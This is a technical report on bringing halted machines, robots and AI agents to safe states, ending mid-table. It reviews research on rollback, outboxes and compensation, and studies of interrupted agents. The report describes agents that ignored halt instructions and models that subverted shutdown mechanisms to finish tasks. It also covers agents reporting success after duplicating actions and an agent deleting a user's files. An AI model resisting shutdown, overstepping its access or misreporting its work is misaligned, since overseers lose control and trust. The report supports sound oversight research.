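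The update that followed improved recognition, changed the priorities and slowed the cars when they detected a possible construction zone. It also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. The whole driverless fleet had the update by the end of June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recorded eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none involving collisions or injuries. Waymo has not solved the problem and for now avoids it by keeping the cars off freeways.

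Waymo's other recalls also concern cars that failed to stop or did not stay stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers encounters with school buses, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers encounters with floods.

| Recall | What the cars did | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped for a school bus, then moved off while its lights were still flashing | Response: the car had already stopped |
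| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | Response: the car had detected the water |
| June 2026 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Recognition, response or both |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No final fix by 30 November |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Corrected by a software update |

According to the school bus report, Waymo had designed features to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. Designers have to balance the risk that a car will block streets by stopping too readily against the risk that it will drive past a flagman by not stopping readily enough. Waymo's cars made both errors over these twelve months. Better sensors would help, but in at least two of the recalls the car had already detected what it needed to.

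### Stop categories for machines

Factory machines have had standard kinds of stop for much longer. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three.

| Stop category | What happens | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control system removes power immediately, and the machine coasts or its brakes stop it | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then the control system removes power | Off |
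| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and hold it there | On |

A saw can use category 0. A heavy spindle that would coast for a minute stops faster in category 1, because its motor can act as a brake. Category 2 suits a machine that has to hold its position, but a fault could restart the machine, so a safety function has to monitor whether it stays still.

The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. Both end with the power off, so they are safe only if the machine has a passive safe state.

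### Arms that drop their loads

Most industrial robot arms meet this assumption with brakes in their joints. Electricity holds the brakes open against springs, which apply them when the power fails. If a brake takes 0.1 seconds to grip, the arm could fall about 5 cm, or less if friction in the gears slows it. Some light arms have brakes on only a few joints, or none, and sag until they hit something.

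The gripper needs a safe state of its own. When the power fails, a suction cup loses its hold as air leaks in, and an electromagnet lets go immediately. Designers can use springs that close the fingers, a valve that traps the vacuum, or a permanent magnet that needs power only to release. A gripper that holds on without power can also trap someone's hand, so rescuers need a way to open it manually.

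### Why a balancing robot falls

Cutting the power to a two-legged robot in mid-stride makes it fall. If its joints go limp, its legs fold, and the body can drop 0.7 metres in less than 0.4 seconds unless friction slows it. Locking the joints with brakes helps only if the robot has both feet flat on the floor and its weight above them. If it is on one foot, it topples with its joints still locked.

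A simple model treats the robot as a weight on top of a stiff leg. The tilt grows at a rate set by the time constant:

τ = √(height of the centre of mass / g) = √(0.9 / 9.81) ≈ 0.3 seconds

If a robot starts at rest with a tilt of 1°, the tilt reaches 10° after about 0.9 seconds. That is roughly the process safety time for a standing robot whose balance control has failed, and it is too short for a person to intervene.

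The same model shows where a walking robot must put its foot in order to stop. Roboticists call this the capture point:

distance ahead of the centre of mass = speed × τ

A robot walking at 1 m/s has its capture point 30 cm ahead, so it must take at least one more step to make a controlled stop. It is inside what control engineers call its safe set only while it can still reach a suitable foothold in time.

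Boston Dynamics gives programmers of Spot, its four-legged robot, two levels of emergency stop. One cuts the power immediately. The other lets the robot settle on the ground first, which corresponds to category 1.

### Standards for robots that balance

ISO 10218, the established standard for industrial robots, was developed around arms fixed to the floor. In 2025 an ISO committee was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they fall over without continuous control. Its scope includes legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. The central difficulty is that if an emergency stop makes a robot fall, the fall may create a new hazard for the people the stop is supposed to protect.

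A study group of the IEEE, an engineers' association, reported in 2025 on what such standards would need. It focused on how to classify humanoid robots, how to measure their stability, and how they should behave around people. Buyers cannot compare robots, and inspectors cannot approve them, without an agreed stability test that measures how hard a push a robot can take and how far it travels before it stops.

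Agility Robotics announced in March 2025 that its two-legged warehouse robot, Digit, had a category 1 stop. Customers at that time kept people out of the robot's work area, which reduces the harm from a fall regardless of the stop category.

Public data on falls come mostly from demonstrations. At a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started and most did not finish. The winner fell once in 21 km, with human helpers running alongside. At that rate, a warehouse robot walking 10 km a day would fall about every two days. One race by one robot is a very weak basis for an estimate, and robots have improved since, but even a rate a hundred times lower would mean a fall or two per robot each year. Race results do not show how a robot behaves when someone orders it to stop.

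### A robot carrying a box downstairs

Suppose a 65 kg robot is carrying a 15 kg box down a staircase. It has six steps left, each 17 cm high, and one foot is in the air when someone orders it to stop. Each further step takes one second.

| Stop | What must keep working | For how long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Nothing | – | The robot and the box fall down the stairs |
| Lock the joints | Brakes | – | The robot topples, because it has only one foot on a stair |
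| Finish the step and stand | Legs, grip, balance sensors and battery | Half a second to plant the foot, then until help arrives | Safe while the power lasts and nobody pushes it |
| Finish the step, sit on the stairs, then cut the power | The same | About 10 seconds | No further power needed, but the robot or the box may slide |
| Walk to the bottom, put the box down, kneel, then cut the power | The same, plus the sensors that find each stair | About 15 seconds | A passive safe state |

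A fall from this height releases about 1,350 joules, compared with 550 on a level floor. Anyone below would be in the path of both the robot and the box.

Once the robot's weight has moved too far forward for the foot still on the stairs to bring it back, the robot has to complete the step. It also has to limit its speed, because it can place its foot only where there is a stair. If each tread is 28 cm deep, the capture point at 0.5 m/s is 15 cm ahead, within reach of the next tread. At 1 m/s it is 30 cm ahead, and one step may not be enough. The real limit is lower, because descending adds speed that the simple model leaves out.

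Standing is the best first response because it gives the robot or its operator time to choose the next one, but it uses power. If the robot draws 400 watts while standing and has 100 watt-hours left, it can stand for 15 minutes, or less if its motors overheat. If the sensors and legs are working, it should walk to the bottom. If the sensors that find the stairs have failed, it should sit where it is. If a leg motor is failing, it may have to sit at once and accept that the box could slide. This is a staged shutdown, and the fault determines how many stages are still available.

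The right way to stop also depends on the hazard. If the box has pinned someone's hand against the wall, the arms must stop pushing immediately, but the legs must keep working to protect anyone below. A single button that cuts all power would stop the arms pushing but could make the robot fall on the person below. A better design gives the arms and legs separate safety functions, and backs the arms away from an obstruction while keeping hold of the box.

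### Halting the AI agent that controls the robot

An AI agent may choose the robot's actions, such as which box to carry and where to put it. Halting the agent is different from cutting power to the motors. As the staircase case shows, balance, grip and the stored stopping sequence should run on a separate controller that takes over when the agent stops sending commands. This is the Simplex arrangement with the robot's body as the process. The controller must run on board because a network failure can cut off an agent on a remote server, just as it can cut off a drone's pilot.

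The controller also has to track how far the task has progressed. A robot told to stop should stand still in an empty corridor, finish its step on a staircase, and lower the patient if it is helping someone out of bed. A designer can write these responses into the controller for a short list of tasks, but not for every task that might be given to an agent that accepts any instruction. Such an agent would have to supply a stopping plan before each stage of a task. The controller would have to check the plan before allowing the stage to begin, because an unchecked plan could fail along with the agent that wrote it.

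A robot in a passive safe state may still leave its task in a dangerous one. If it puts a pan of oil on a lit hob, then kneels and powers off, the oil keeps heating. The safe state for that task requires the hob to be off, so either the on-board controller must be able to turn it off or the hob needs its own safety function.

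## Bringing a halted AI agent to a safe state, from 2024

An AI agent that works only through software can also leave a task in a dangerous state when someone halts it. It may have deleted half a set of files or told customers about a change that has not happened.

### What remains after the model stops

An agent consists of a language model and a program around it, often called a harness. The harness gives the model its instructions, keeps a record of the task and carries out the model's tool calls, which are requests for actions such as running a command or sending an email. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database, and an operator ends the model process.

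| Part of the agent | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Model | Makes no more decisions |
| Harness | May finish a tool call already under way, or restart the model automatically |
| Credentials, such as database passwords | Stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them |
| Sub-agents, which the main agent started to do part of the work | Keep running unless someone stops each one |
| Triggers, such as a nightly schedule | Start the agent again |
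| Effects in other systems | Remain, including the half-copied database |

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts most of these parts as state that a designer has to govern. Its survey of 435 works found that researchers had focused more on storing and retrieving such state than on recovering from errors in it.

Sub-agents are easy to overlook. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a chain in which a person delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to an executing agent, which calls a tool that starts another agent. In Tallam's design, each link passes on fewer permissions than it received, and permissions expire, so a forgotten sub-agent eventually loses its access. But expiry can also block the clean-up. For example, an agent with a one-hour permission cannot use it to delete a partial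 copy two hours after the halt.

GoEX, a 2024 design by Shishir Patil and colleagues, was an early proposal for undoing agents' actions. It let a person check a model's actions after they had run and reverse the unwanted ones. Later systems differ mainly in which effects they can reverse.

### Restoring local state

A harness can save the agent's files and memory at a checkpoint and restore them later. This works for things that only the agent has changed. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent works on a shadow copy of the files. The system moves changes to the real files only after checking them, so it can undo a step by discarding the shadow copy.

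Chen and colleagues compared this with Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, in 15 trials of five scripted failures.

| Method | Median time to roll back | Median differences left in the files | Trials in which the task could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 22 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Once an agent has been halted, leftover files matter, but a difference of a few milliseconds does not. Git restore leaves untracked new files in place. The more thorough Git method removed them but did not restore file permissions that the agent had changed.

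Even a perfect restore may not help if the agent then repeats its mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Using an AI model, they judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, they judged that the error lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agents would have repeated it. Nobody has yet checked a sample of these judgments by hand. Almost none of the runs touched a shared or outside system, so a restore would probably be enough in a smaller share of runs that do.

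Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can also cause harm. If the agent made a payment after the checkpoint, its restored memory does not include the payment, and it may pay again. Wang and colleagues cite a security study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment after a rollback.

### Holding outside effects in a queue

Holding back an email is easier than undoing one. Cordon keeps outward actions in a queue, called an outbox, until it has checked the whole task. In one of its examples, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the message might reveal the key. If someone halts the agent before Cordon releases the message, nobody receives it.

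Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which an unprotected agent always carried out a harmful action. Cordon stopped all 45 actions before they took effect. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. However, the definition of a violation came from the same rules that Cordon enforces, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other kinds of harm.

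Cordon also has rules for a crash, which apply equally well to a sudden halt.

| State of the task at the crash | What Cordon does on restart |
|---|---|
| Ready, with nothing executed | Aborts |
| Executing, with an incomplete record | Refers the task to a person, because it cannot tell how far the command got |
| Under validation | Validates again |
| Approved but not fully applied | Finishes if the files still match its list, and otherwise rolls back |
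| Outside effect already sent | Does not send it again without evidence that the first attempt failed |

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone. Reversible actions, such as a hotel reservation, run immediately and have a compensating action that can undo them. Bufferable actions, such as writing a local file, wait until the task commits. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, wait at a gate, and the agent receives a notice that the action is queued. Atomix opens the gate only when the list of the task's actions is complete and no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive.

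Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate on tasks that included sending an email, and made each task abort for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or a failed tool. Each method could have wrongly sent up to 500 emails.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

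Every method also delivered all 500 valid emails. Two older methods matched Atomix's zero, but they needed more custom code for each tool. The last row matters most to users of such a system, because a person has to classify every tool correctly.

The gate adds little when the only problem is an unreliable tool. In a separate test with customer-service tasks, each tool call had a 30 per cent chance of a fault. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, checkpoint-and-replay finished 16, and no other method finished more than two.

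A queue has limits that better software will not remove. An agent that needs to know whether a supplier has stock must send the question before it can continue, so the question cannot wait in the queue. Atomix has to release two irreversible actions one after the other, so it has the same problem as a saga with two pivots. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that only the receiving services could prevent this, by supporting a joint commit. Cordon and Atomix protect only the tool calls that pass through them.

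### Undoing completed steps in reverse order

Once an action has taken effect outside the system, the agent can only compensate for it, as in the sagas that database researchers proposed in 1987. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of agents. It records each operation's inputs and outputs, the action that would reverse it, and any related operations. If a flight booking fails, SagaLLM can identify which hotel and train bookings to cancel.

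Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, use an ordinary program instead of the language model to handle recovery. RAC logs each tool call and pairs it with a tool that undoes it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". When a call fails, RAC retries it and then looks for an alternative. If neither works, RAC undoes every logged action, starting with the most recent.

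RAC takes the pairs from the developer's settings or from the tool's own description. If it finds none there, it gets them from a language model. For a halted agent, that model may be the part that someone has switched off, so developers should declare the pairs in advance. They also need to give the recovery program its own credentials.

In the hardest test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. An ordinary agent failed every time, even with instructions on how to recover. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every method failed in all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but the failures show that none can yet guarantee a clean reversal.

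In a larger test with telecom customers, declining a task without leaving side effects counted as a success. By that measure, SagaLLM succeeded in 100 per cent of cases and RAC in 99 per cent, but SagaLLM completed only 2 per cent of the tasks, while RAC completed 99 per cent. Perera and colleagues could not get the published SagaLLM code to work and repaired it themselves, so the SagaLLM results are for their version.

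Compensation can also run out of control. In one test without limits on time or cost, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up.

If RAC cannot find a way to undo a tool's action, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this so that harmless commands, such as printing text on a screen, would not raise errors. RAC could therefore report a complete rollback after the agent had emailed a thousand customers.

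### Withdrawing an old run's authority

A halted run can still deliver results. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, measured this in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They aborted requests in 18 trials, and the application still received 170 tokens (short pieces of text) from the old runs because those tokens were already queued for delivery.

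The RETIRE system gives each run a version number and checks it again at the moment of delivery. When a new run replaces an old one, RETIRE first withdraws the old run's permission to publish. It then stops the remaining work, hands over any computation that the new run can reuse, and cleans up. RETIRE delivered no obsolete tokens, and the new run produced its first token a median of 17.1 per cent sooner than after an ordinary abort and restart.

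Zhang and colleagues also replayed the timing of 24 real interruptions to coding agents, all of which had happened within two minutes. Ordinary aborts let through 40,499 obsolete tokens, while RETIRE let through none.

A few late tokens could do real damage if they completed an instruction to delete a file. RETIRE leaves such outside actions to the harness, so a complete halt needs the same check in every system the agent can change. For example, a database can store the highest run number (called a fencing token) it has received and refuse commands with a lower one.

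If operators clean up before withdrawing the old run's authority, a late command from that run may recreate what they removed.

### When a retry is safe

After a halt, the log often ends with a request that has no recorded answer. Wang and colleagues give three conditions, any one of which makes it safe to send the request again:

- there is evidence that the first attempt did not take effect
- repeating the action has no further effect, as with setting a balance to £500
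- the receiving system recognises duplicates and ignores them

A missing reply does not show that an action failed, because the reply may have been lost after the action succeeded. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that simply retried after a lost reply duplicated the action's effect in 53 per cent of trials.

The unique request numbers that booking programs use meet the third condition, but they are harder to apply to agents because the model rewrites the request each time. If the harness calculates the number from the request's text, a small change in wording produces a new number, and the bank treats the retry as a new payment. The harness should create the number once, save it before sending anything, and use it for every retry. In another cited benchmark, adding such a number to every write cut duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent.

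### A database migration halted at five points

The specification method in IEC 61511 also works for an agent's task. The example below applies it to an invented migration. The example is not a published standard for AI agents, and a real company would have to supply its own figures.

An agent has to move 500 GB of customer records to a new server. The old database stays in use while a program copies the records at 50 MB per second, which takes about 2 hours 47 minutes. Customers keep changing their details during the copy, and the old database stores those changes until the new one has read them through a link called a change feed.

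When the new database has caught up, the agent asks for the switch. The switch pauses all changes for a few seconds, points customer traffic at the new database and lets changes resume. A return feed then keeps the old database up to date for a week, in case the company needs to go back to it. After that, the agent deletes the old database.

| Moment of the halt | Safe state | Action that reaches it | Deadline | What must outlast the halt |
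|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copy | Old database in use, no new server | Delete the empty server | None, but the server costs money | Permission to delete that server |
| During the copy | Old database in use, no unread changes piling up | Remove the feed and the partial copy, or finish the copy | 12 hours | Permission to remove both, or the copying program and its record of progress |
| During the switch | One database in use and accepting changes | Resume changes on the database that receives the traffic | 30 seconds | A switching program with control of both databases and the traffic |
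| After the switch | New database in use, old one up to date | Leave the traffic alone and keep the return feed running | None while the feed runs, 12 hours if it stops | The return feed and the website's own database password |
| After the deletion | New database in use, with a tested backup | Make and test a backup | 24 hours, the most data the company is willing to lose | The backup program and its access to storage |

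If halting the agent during the copy also stops the program that reads the change feed, unread changes build up on the old server's disk. At 5 GB an hour, they fill 60 GB of spare space in 12 hours, and then the old database can no longer accept changes. Some databases, including PostgreSQL, keep unread changes without limit unless an administrator sets one. An operator may miss the problem because customers notice nothing when the agent stops.

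Whether to finish or undo the copy depends on the reason for the halt. If the model provider had an outage when the copy was 80 per cent complete, the copying program can finish in about 33 minutes. If someone halted the agent because it was copying the records to the wrong place, finishing would put more records there.

During the switch, changes are paused, so no customer can save anything, and the website starts to show errors after 30 seconds. Suppose a monitor takes 5 seconds to notice that the agent has stopped, 5 more to withdraw its authority and find out where the traffic is going, and 5 to order the right database to accept changes. If the database takes another 5 seconds to respond, customers can save again 20 seconds after the agent stopped. A person could not do this reliably in the time available.

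The agent should therefore only request the switch, and a small, separate program should carry it out. Before moving the traffic, that program checks that the new database has every change. The traffic setting works like the commit record in a database transaction, because that single setting determines which database is authoritative.

After the switch, customers are using the new database, so going back can lose their changes, even though it looks like the cautious choice. If they make 300 changes a minute and the company goes back after 20 minutes without a return feed, it loses 6,000 changes. As long as the return feed works, it prevents this loss and moves the point of no return from the switch to the deletion a week later.

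Revoking credentials can cause an outage at this stage. If the agent created the password that the website uses for the new database, an operator who revokes every credential the agent created will cut off every customer. The website needs a password from an account that the halt does not affect.

After the deletion, the company can only continue with the plan. Restoring a week-old backup at the same speed would take another 2 hours 47 minutes and lose a week of changes. If the agent is halted partway through the deletion, finishing is safer, because half a database is useless and still contains personal data. The deletion is the one step in this plan that nobody can reverse, so the agent should need a person's approval for it.

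The halt itself follows the same order at every stage:

1. Raise the run number, so that both databases and the traffic controls refuse further commands from the agent.
2. Stop the model, its sub-agents, its triggers and the part of the harness that makes tool calls. The feeds, the copying program and the switching program run separately and continue.
3. Read the actual state of the databases and the traffic setting, because the agent's log may be out of date.
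4. Have a recovery program carry out the action in the table.
5. Confirm that the safe state holds, and only then revoke the recovery program's credentials.

The recovery program needs much less access than the agent had. During the copy, for example, it must be able to remove one feed and one partial copy, but it does not need to read customer records. Tallam lists six ways to interrupt an agent, including narrowing its permissions, pausing and rolling back. That design has not yet been fully tested with working agents.

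### A payment halted halfway

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's £4,800 invoice by bank transfer and then mark it as paid. If someone halts the agent before it contacts the bank, no money has moved and the invoice is correctly marked unpaid.

The difficult case is a halt after the agent has sent the payment request but before the bank has answered. The recovery program should query the bank for the status of the payment with that request number. Until the bank answers, the program should mark the invoice as "payment uncertain", because a colleague might pay it by hand if it still showed as unpaid. The deadline is the next time the accounts department pays all outstanding invoices.

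If the bank has made the transfer, the recovery program should mark the invoice as paid, because undoing the transfer would require the supplier to return the money. Whether or not the bank has made the transfer, recovery needs permission to read the payment's status and update one invoice. Permission to send money can end when the agent halts.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Some actions, such as emailing a confidential figure, have no compensating action. The usual advice to designers is to delay such actions, require approval for them, or put them last.

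Delay works when nobody needs the result yet, as in Atomix's email test. But a delayed message can become false. A notice that the website will close at 6 p.m. will mislead readers if the queue releases it at 7.

Approval takes time, and its reliability depends on the reviewer. Requiring approval for every risky workflow raised Cordon's mean task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. The test used fixed approval policies, and a person reading each request would probably take longer. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error.

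Putting the irreversible action last is the most reliable of the three, but many tasks don't allow it. In the migration, the company has to warn customers before the switch. It can reduce the risk by wording the warning so that it remains true if someone halts the agent at 1 a.m., such as "Service may be interrupted between 2 and 4 a.m." rather than "We are moving your account tonight."

All of this depends on knowing which actions are irreversible. RAC treats a tool with no known undo as harmless, while Cordon rejects tools whose effects it cannot describe or records them as violations. For an agent that someone may need to halt, it is safer to assume that an unknown action is irreversible, because if that assumption is wrong, the result is a delay or an unnecessary approval.

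An agent that negotiates with a supplier by email is even harder to bring to a safe state, because nearly every step is irreversible and the agent needs each answer before it can write the next message. If someone halts the agent, the supplier may go on relying on the agent's last offer. The closest thing to a safe state is a handover to a person who has the whole correspondence, knows what the agent has promised, and can reply before the supplier acts on that offer.

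## Experiments and field reports on interrupted AI agents, 2025 to 2026

A person can take over a halted agent's work only if the agent has really stopped and its record of the work is correct. Researchers have tested both conditions in experiments, and users' reports of failed recoveries provide rougher evidence.

### Whether agents stop when told to

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents the harmless job of logging in to a server, checking its disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, and writing a summary. After the agent's first or second command, it received an instruction to halt. The instruction appeared at the end of the command's output in half the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

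None of the 40 agents stopped after the halt instruction. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. No agent mentioned the instruction when it appeared in command output. All 20 agents that received it as a message acknowledged it but finished the work anyway.

On the same server, with the halt in the command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. With only 20 trials, Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. All these models are well behind current ones, so the figures are weak evidence of how a new model would respond.

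In a 2025 study cited by Munirathinam, Schlatter and colleagues warned models in the middle of a task that their computer environment would shut down before they could finish. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete the task, up to 97 per cent of the time, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

Munirathinam then moved the decision to stop from the model to a program in the harness, which scanned every tool result for the halt marker and ended the run when it found one. On a simulated task with six models, the program stopped all 120 runs that contained a halt marker and none of the 60 that did not. When the decision was left to the same models, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini accounted for 20 of those, and the other five models stopped in only 8 of 100 runs. Munirathinam acknowledges that the program's result follows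 from its design, but the comparison shows how much reliability an operator loses by asking the model to stop instead.

Neither of Munirathinam's experiments measured whether the agent left its task in a safe state. The standard proposed in the same paper lets a halted agent complete the minimal step needed to reach one, but an agent that only reads disk and memory figures doesn't need that step, because it can stop anywhere without harm. The harness program doesn't allow the step. Its halt resembles a category 0 stop on a machine, so a separate program would have to bring the task to a safe state.

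Even a forced stop can leave a command running and a lock in place. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes this happening when a run is killed just after it takes a lock but before it installs the code that responds to a stop signal. The paper recommends testing a stop in every phase of a run, including while a tool is working and while the agent waits to retry, and repeating the most timing-sensitive phases 30 times.

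A voice agent can stop talking when a user interrupts while a booking it has already requested still goes through. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of tests for such agents, found that many benchmarks check whether the agent stops talking when interrupted, but few check the state of the task afterwards.

### Whether agents adapt to a changed instruction

Users often interrupt an agent to change its task rather than end it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested such interruptions in 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. The user might add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a condition. The message arrived when the agent had taken 60 per cent as many steps as it had in an uninterrupted run.

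The researchers tested six models. For comparison, they also ran each model on every task without the message and judged the result against the user's final wishes. The table gives the results for added requirements.

| Model | Tasks completed without the message | Tasks completed with it | Completed only without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 91 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 | 4 |
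| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 | 2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 36 | 5 |

The best model completed 55 per cent of the tasks and the weakest 22 per cent. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message, and extra time helped little after that. Interruptions rarely ruined a task that the agent would otherwise have completed. The message mattered most when it corrected the request, as Opus completed 89 tasks with the correction and 4 without it. It mattered less when it withdrew a condition, because the agents could often meet the final request without hearing of the change.

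In one map task, the user asked for a comparison of walking and driving times, then gave a new starting point. One agent acknowledged the change but left the old address in the form, so it reported times for the wrong route. Another succeeded by replacing the address and recalculating both times. Stopping and restarting the model would not have fixed the failed run, because the old address was in the website's form.

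Zou and colleagues also tried up to three interruptions per task. Opus's success rate rose from 5 per cent with no interruptions to 42 per cent with three. Each message contained information that the agent needed, so the rise does not show that interruption itself helps. DeepSeek completed one fewer task with three interruptions than with two, a difference too small to show that later messages confused it.

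The study measured whether agents reached the new goal, but did not separately count unwanted changes they left behind. An agent could therefore succeed even if it had saved an unwanted draft or put an extra item in a basket.

### Harm that agents do while recovering

An agent can also interrupt itself through mistakes in the code it writes. Suppose it runs a block of code that adds a product to a basket, saves an address and places an order. If placing the order fails, the product is already in the basket and the address is already saved. The agent sees an error, rewrites the block and runs it again.

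Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, searched 13,988 recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and found about 1,900 blocks that had failed after attempting at least one change. They replayed 200 of these and compared the apps' databases before the failure, after it and at the end of the run. In 143 cases, they could confirm that some changes had taken effect and judge the outcome. In 30 of those, the agent did further harm while recovering.

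Older runs were more common in the records than in the sample. After correcting for this, Trofimov and Novikov estimate that 24.6 per cent of such recoveries are harmful, with a range of 15.6 to 34.4 per cent. Two AI models labelled the cases, and one of the researchers reviewed all the harmful ones.

| Kind of harm | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an effect | 20 | Creating a second copy of an address |
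| Deleting something that was there before | 4 | Emptying the user's existing basket |
| Making a wrong change for the first time | 6 | Ordering a product nobody asked for |

The damage remained at the end of the run in all 30 cases. A monitor for repeated calls would have found 75 per cent of the duplicates but only 41 per cent of all harm, since a wrong order or a deletion need not involve a repeated call. Some of the wrong first-time changes may be planning errors that would have happened without the failure.

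The results also support having the harness, rather than the model, create request numbers. In a small trial of 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov had the model supply the numbers, and the model gave repeated operations new numbers. Deriving the number from the content of the call would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 cases it would also have matched changes that the task required, such as putting a product back in the basket after clearing it.

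Nearly all the confirmed cases came from one shopping app. Newer models did less harm in this sample, but 86 of their 100 cases came from one small model, so the difference may not hold for other newer models.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents that received no clear answer to a request. This benchmark, cited earlier for the benefit of request numbers, covered nine models and 25,930 runs on six simulated services. The strongest models handled some faults almost perfectly and others badly.

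| What happened to the request | Runs in which the strongest models duplicated it |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It was delayed and took effect later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

When only the reply was lost, the agent could check the service and see that the action had taken effect. When the request was delayed, the check found nothing, so the agent sent the request again and both eventually took effect. Li proves that checking cannot rule out such duplicates unless the delay has a known limit. An agent that always finishes the task must eventually resend a lost request, and it cannot tell a lost request from a delayed one until the delayed one arrives. In the test, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, and even waiting an hour prevented fewer duplicates than request numbers did.

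Agents reported success in 90 per cent of the runs in which they had duplicated something. An operator who halts an agent and reads its last message could therefore conclude that nothing needs correcting.

### What users report about resume and undo

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) looks for public evidence of recovery in real use. It covers 50 systems: 26 harnesses for coding agents, 12 systems for running agents over long periods and 12 research prototypes. It grades each on eight recovery mechanisms, such as resuming from a checkpoint, undoing changes and asking a person for approval.

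The search found 128 reports of a recovery mechanism in real use. The run recovered fully in 19 and partly in 54, recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. Resuming from a checkpoint worked fully in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback in 1 of 15. Typical problems included sessions that resumed without their settings or only after users deleted old locks by hand. Logs had the best record, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because they let a person work out what had happened and repair it.

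Some mechanisms worked as designed and still caused losses. A user of Aider, a coding agent, undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved work too. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, the undo function reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. A user of Google's Gemini CLI chose "allow always" for an installation that had got stuck, and the agent then deleted files across their home folders.

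None of the harnesses or long-running systems could compensate for an agent's effects on outside services. Two cleaned up their own records after a failure, but neither could cancel a booking or refund a payment. Researchers had tested such compensation in three prototypes, but Hapuarachchi, a co-author of one of them (RAC), found no public report of anyone using compensation in practice.

The figures are not failure rates, because in 98 of the 128 cases the only evidence from users was a fault report on GitHub, and people seldom file a report when something works. Suppose a resume function works 9,900 times in 10,000. If users report one failure in five and one success in 5,000, the public record will contain 20 failures and about 2 successes. The function would seem to work 9 per cent of the time instead of 99 per cent.

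The study also recorded only one outcome for each mechanism in each system, so a harness with a million users counts the same as one with a hundred. Two AI models did the grading and agreed on 298 of 400 grades. An AI model settled the disagreements, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final grade, but no second person checked them independently.

Resuming looks much better in a controlled test. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared 72 matched pairs of briefly interrupted runs. Every run that could resume recovered, and none recovered without that ability. Saved state made the same difference when the interruption wiped the program's memory. But the researchers matched each mechanism to the fault it was built for, whereas a user's crash may also leave a stale lock, a lost setting and a half-finished edit.

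### What a restored agent still carries

A restore can succeed and still produce a combination of files, memory and outside conditions that never existed at the same time. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) identify five ways this can happen. They ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, restored one randomly chosen checkpoint in each run, and checked for all five kinds of mismatch.

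| Problem after the restore | Example | Runs affected, out of 1,735 |
|---|---|---|
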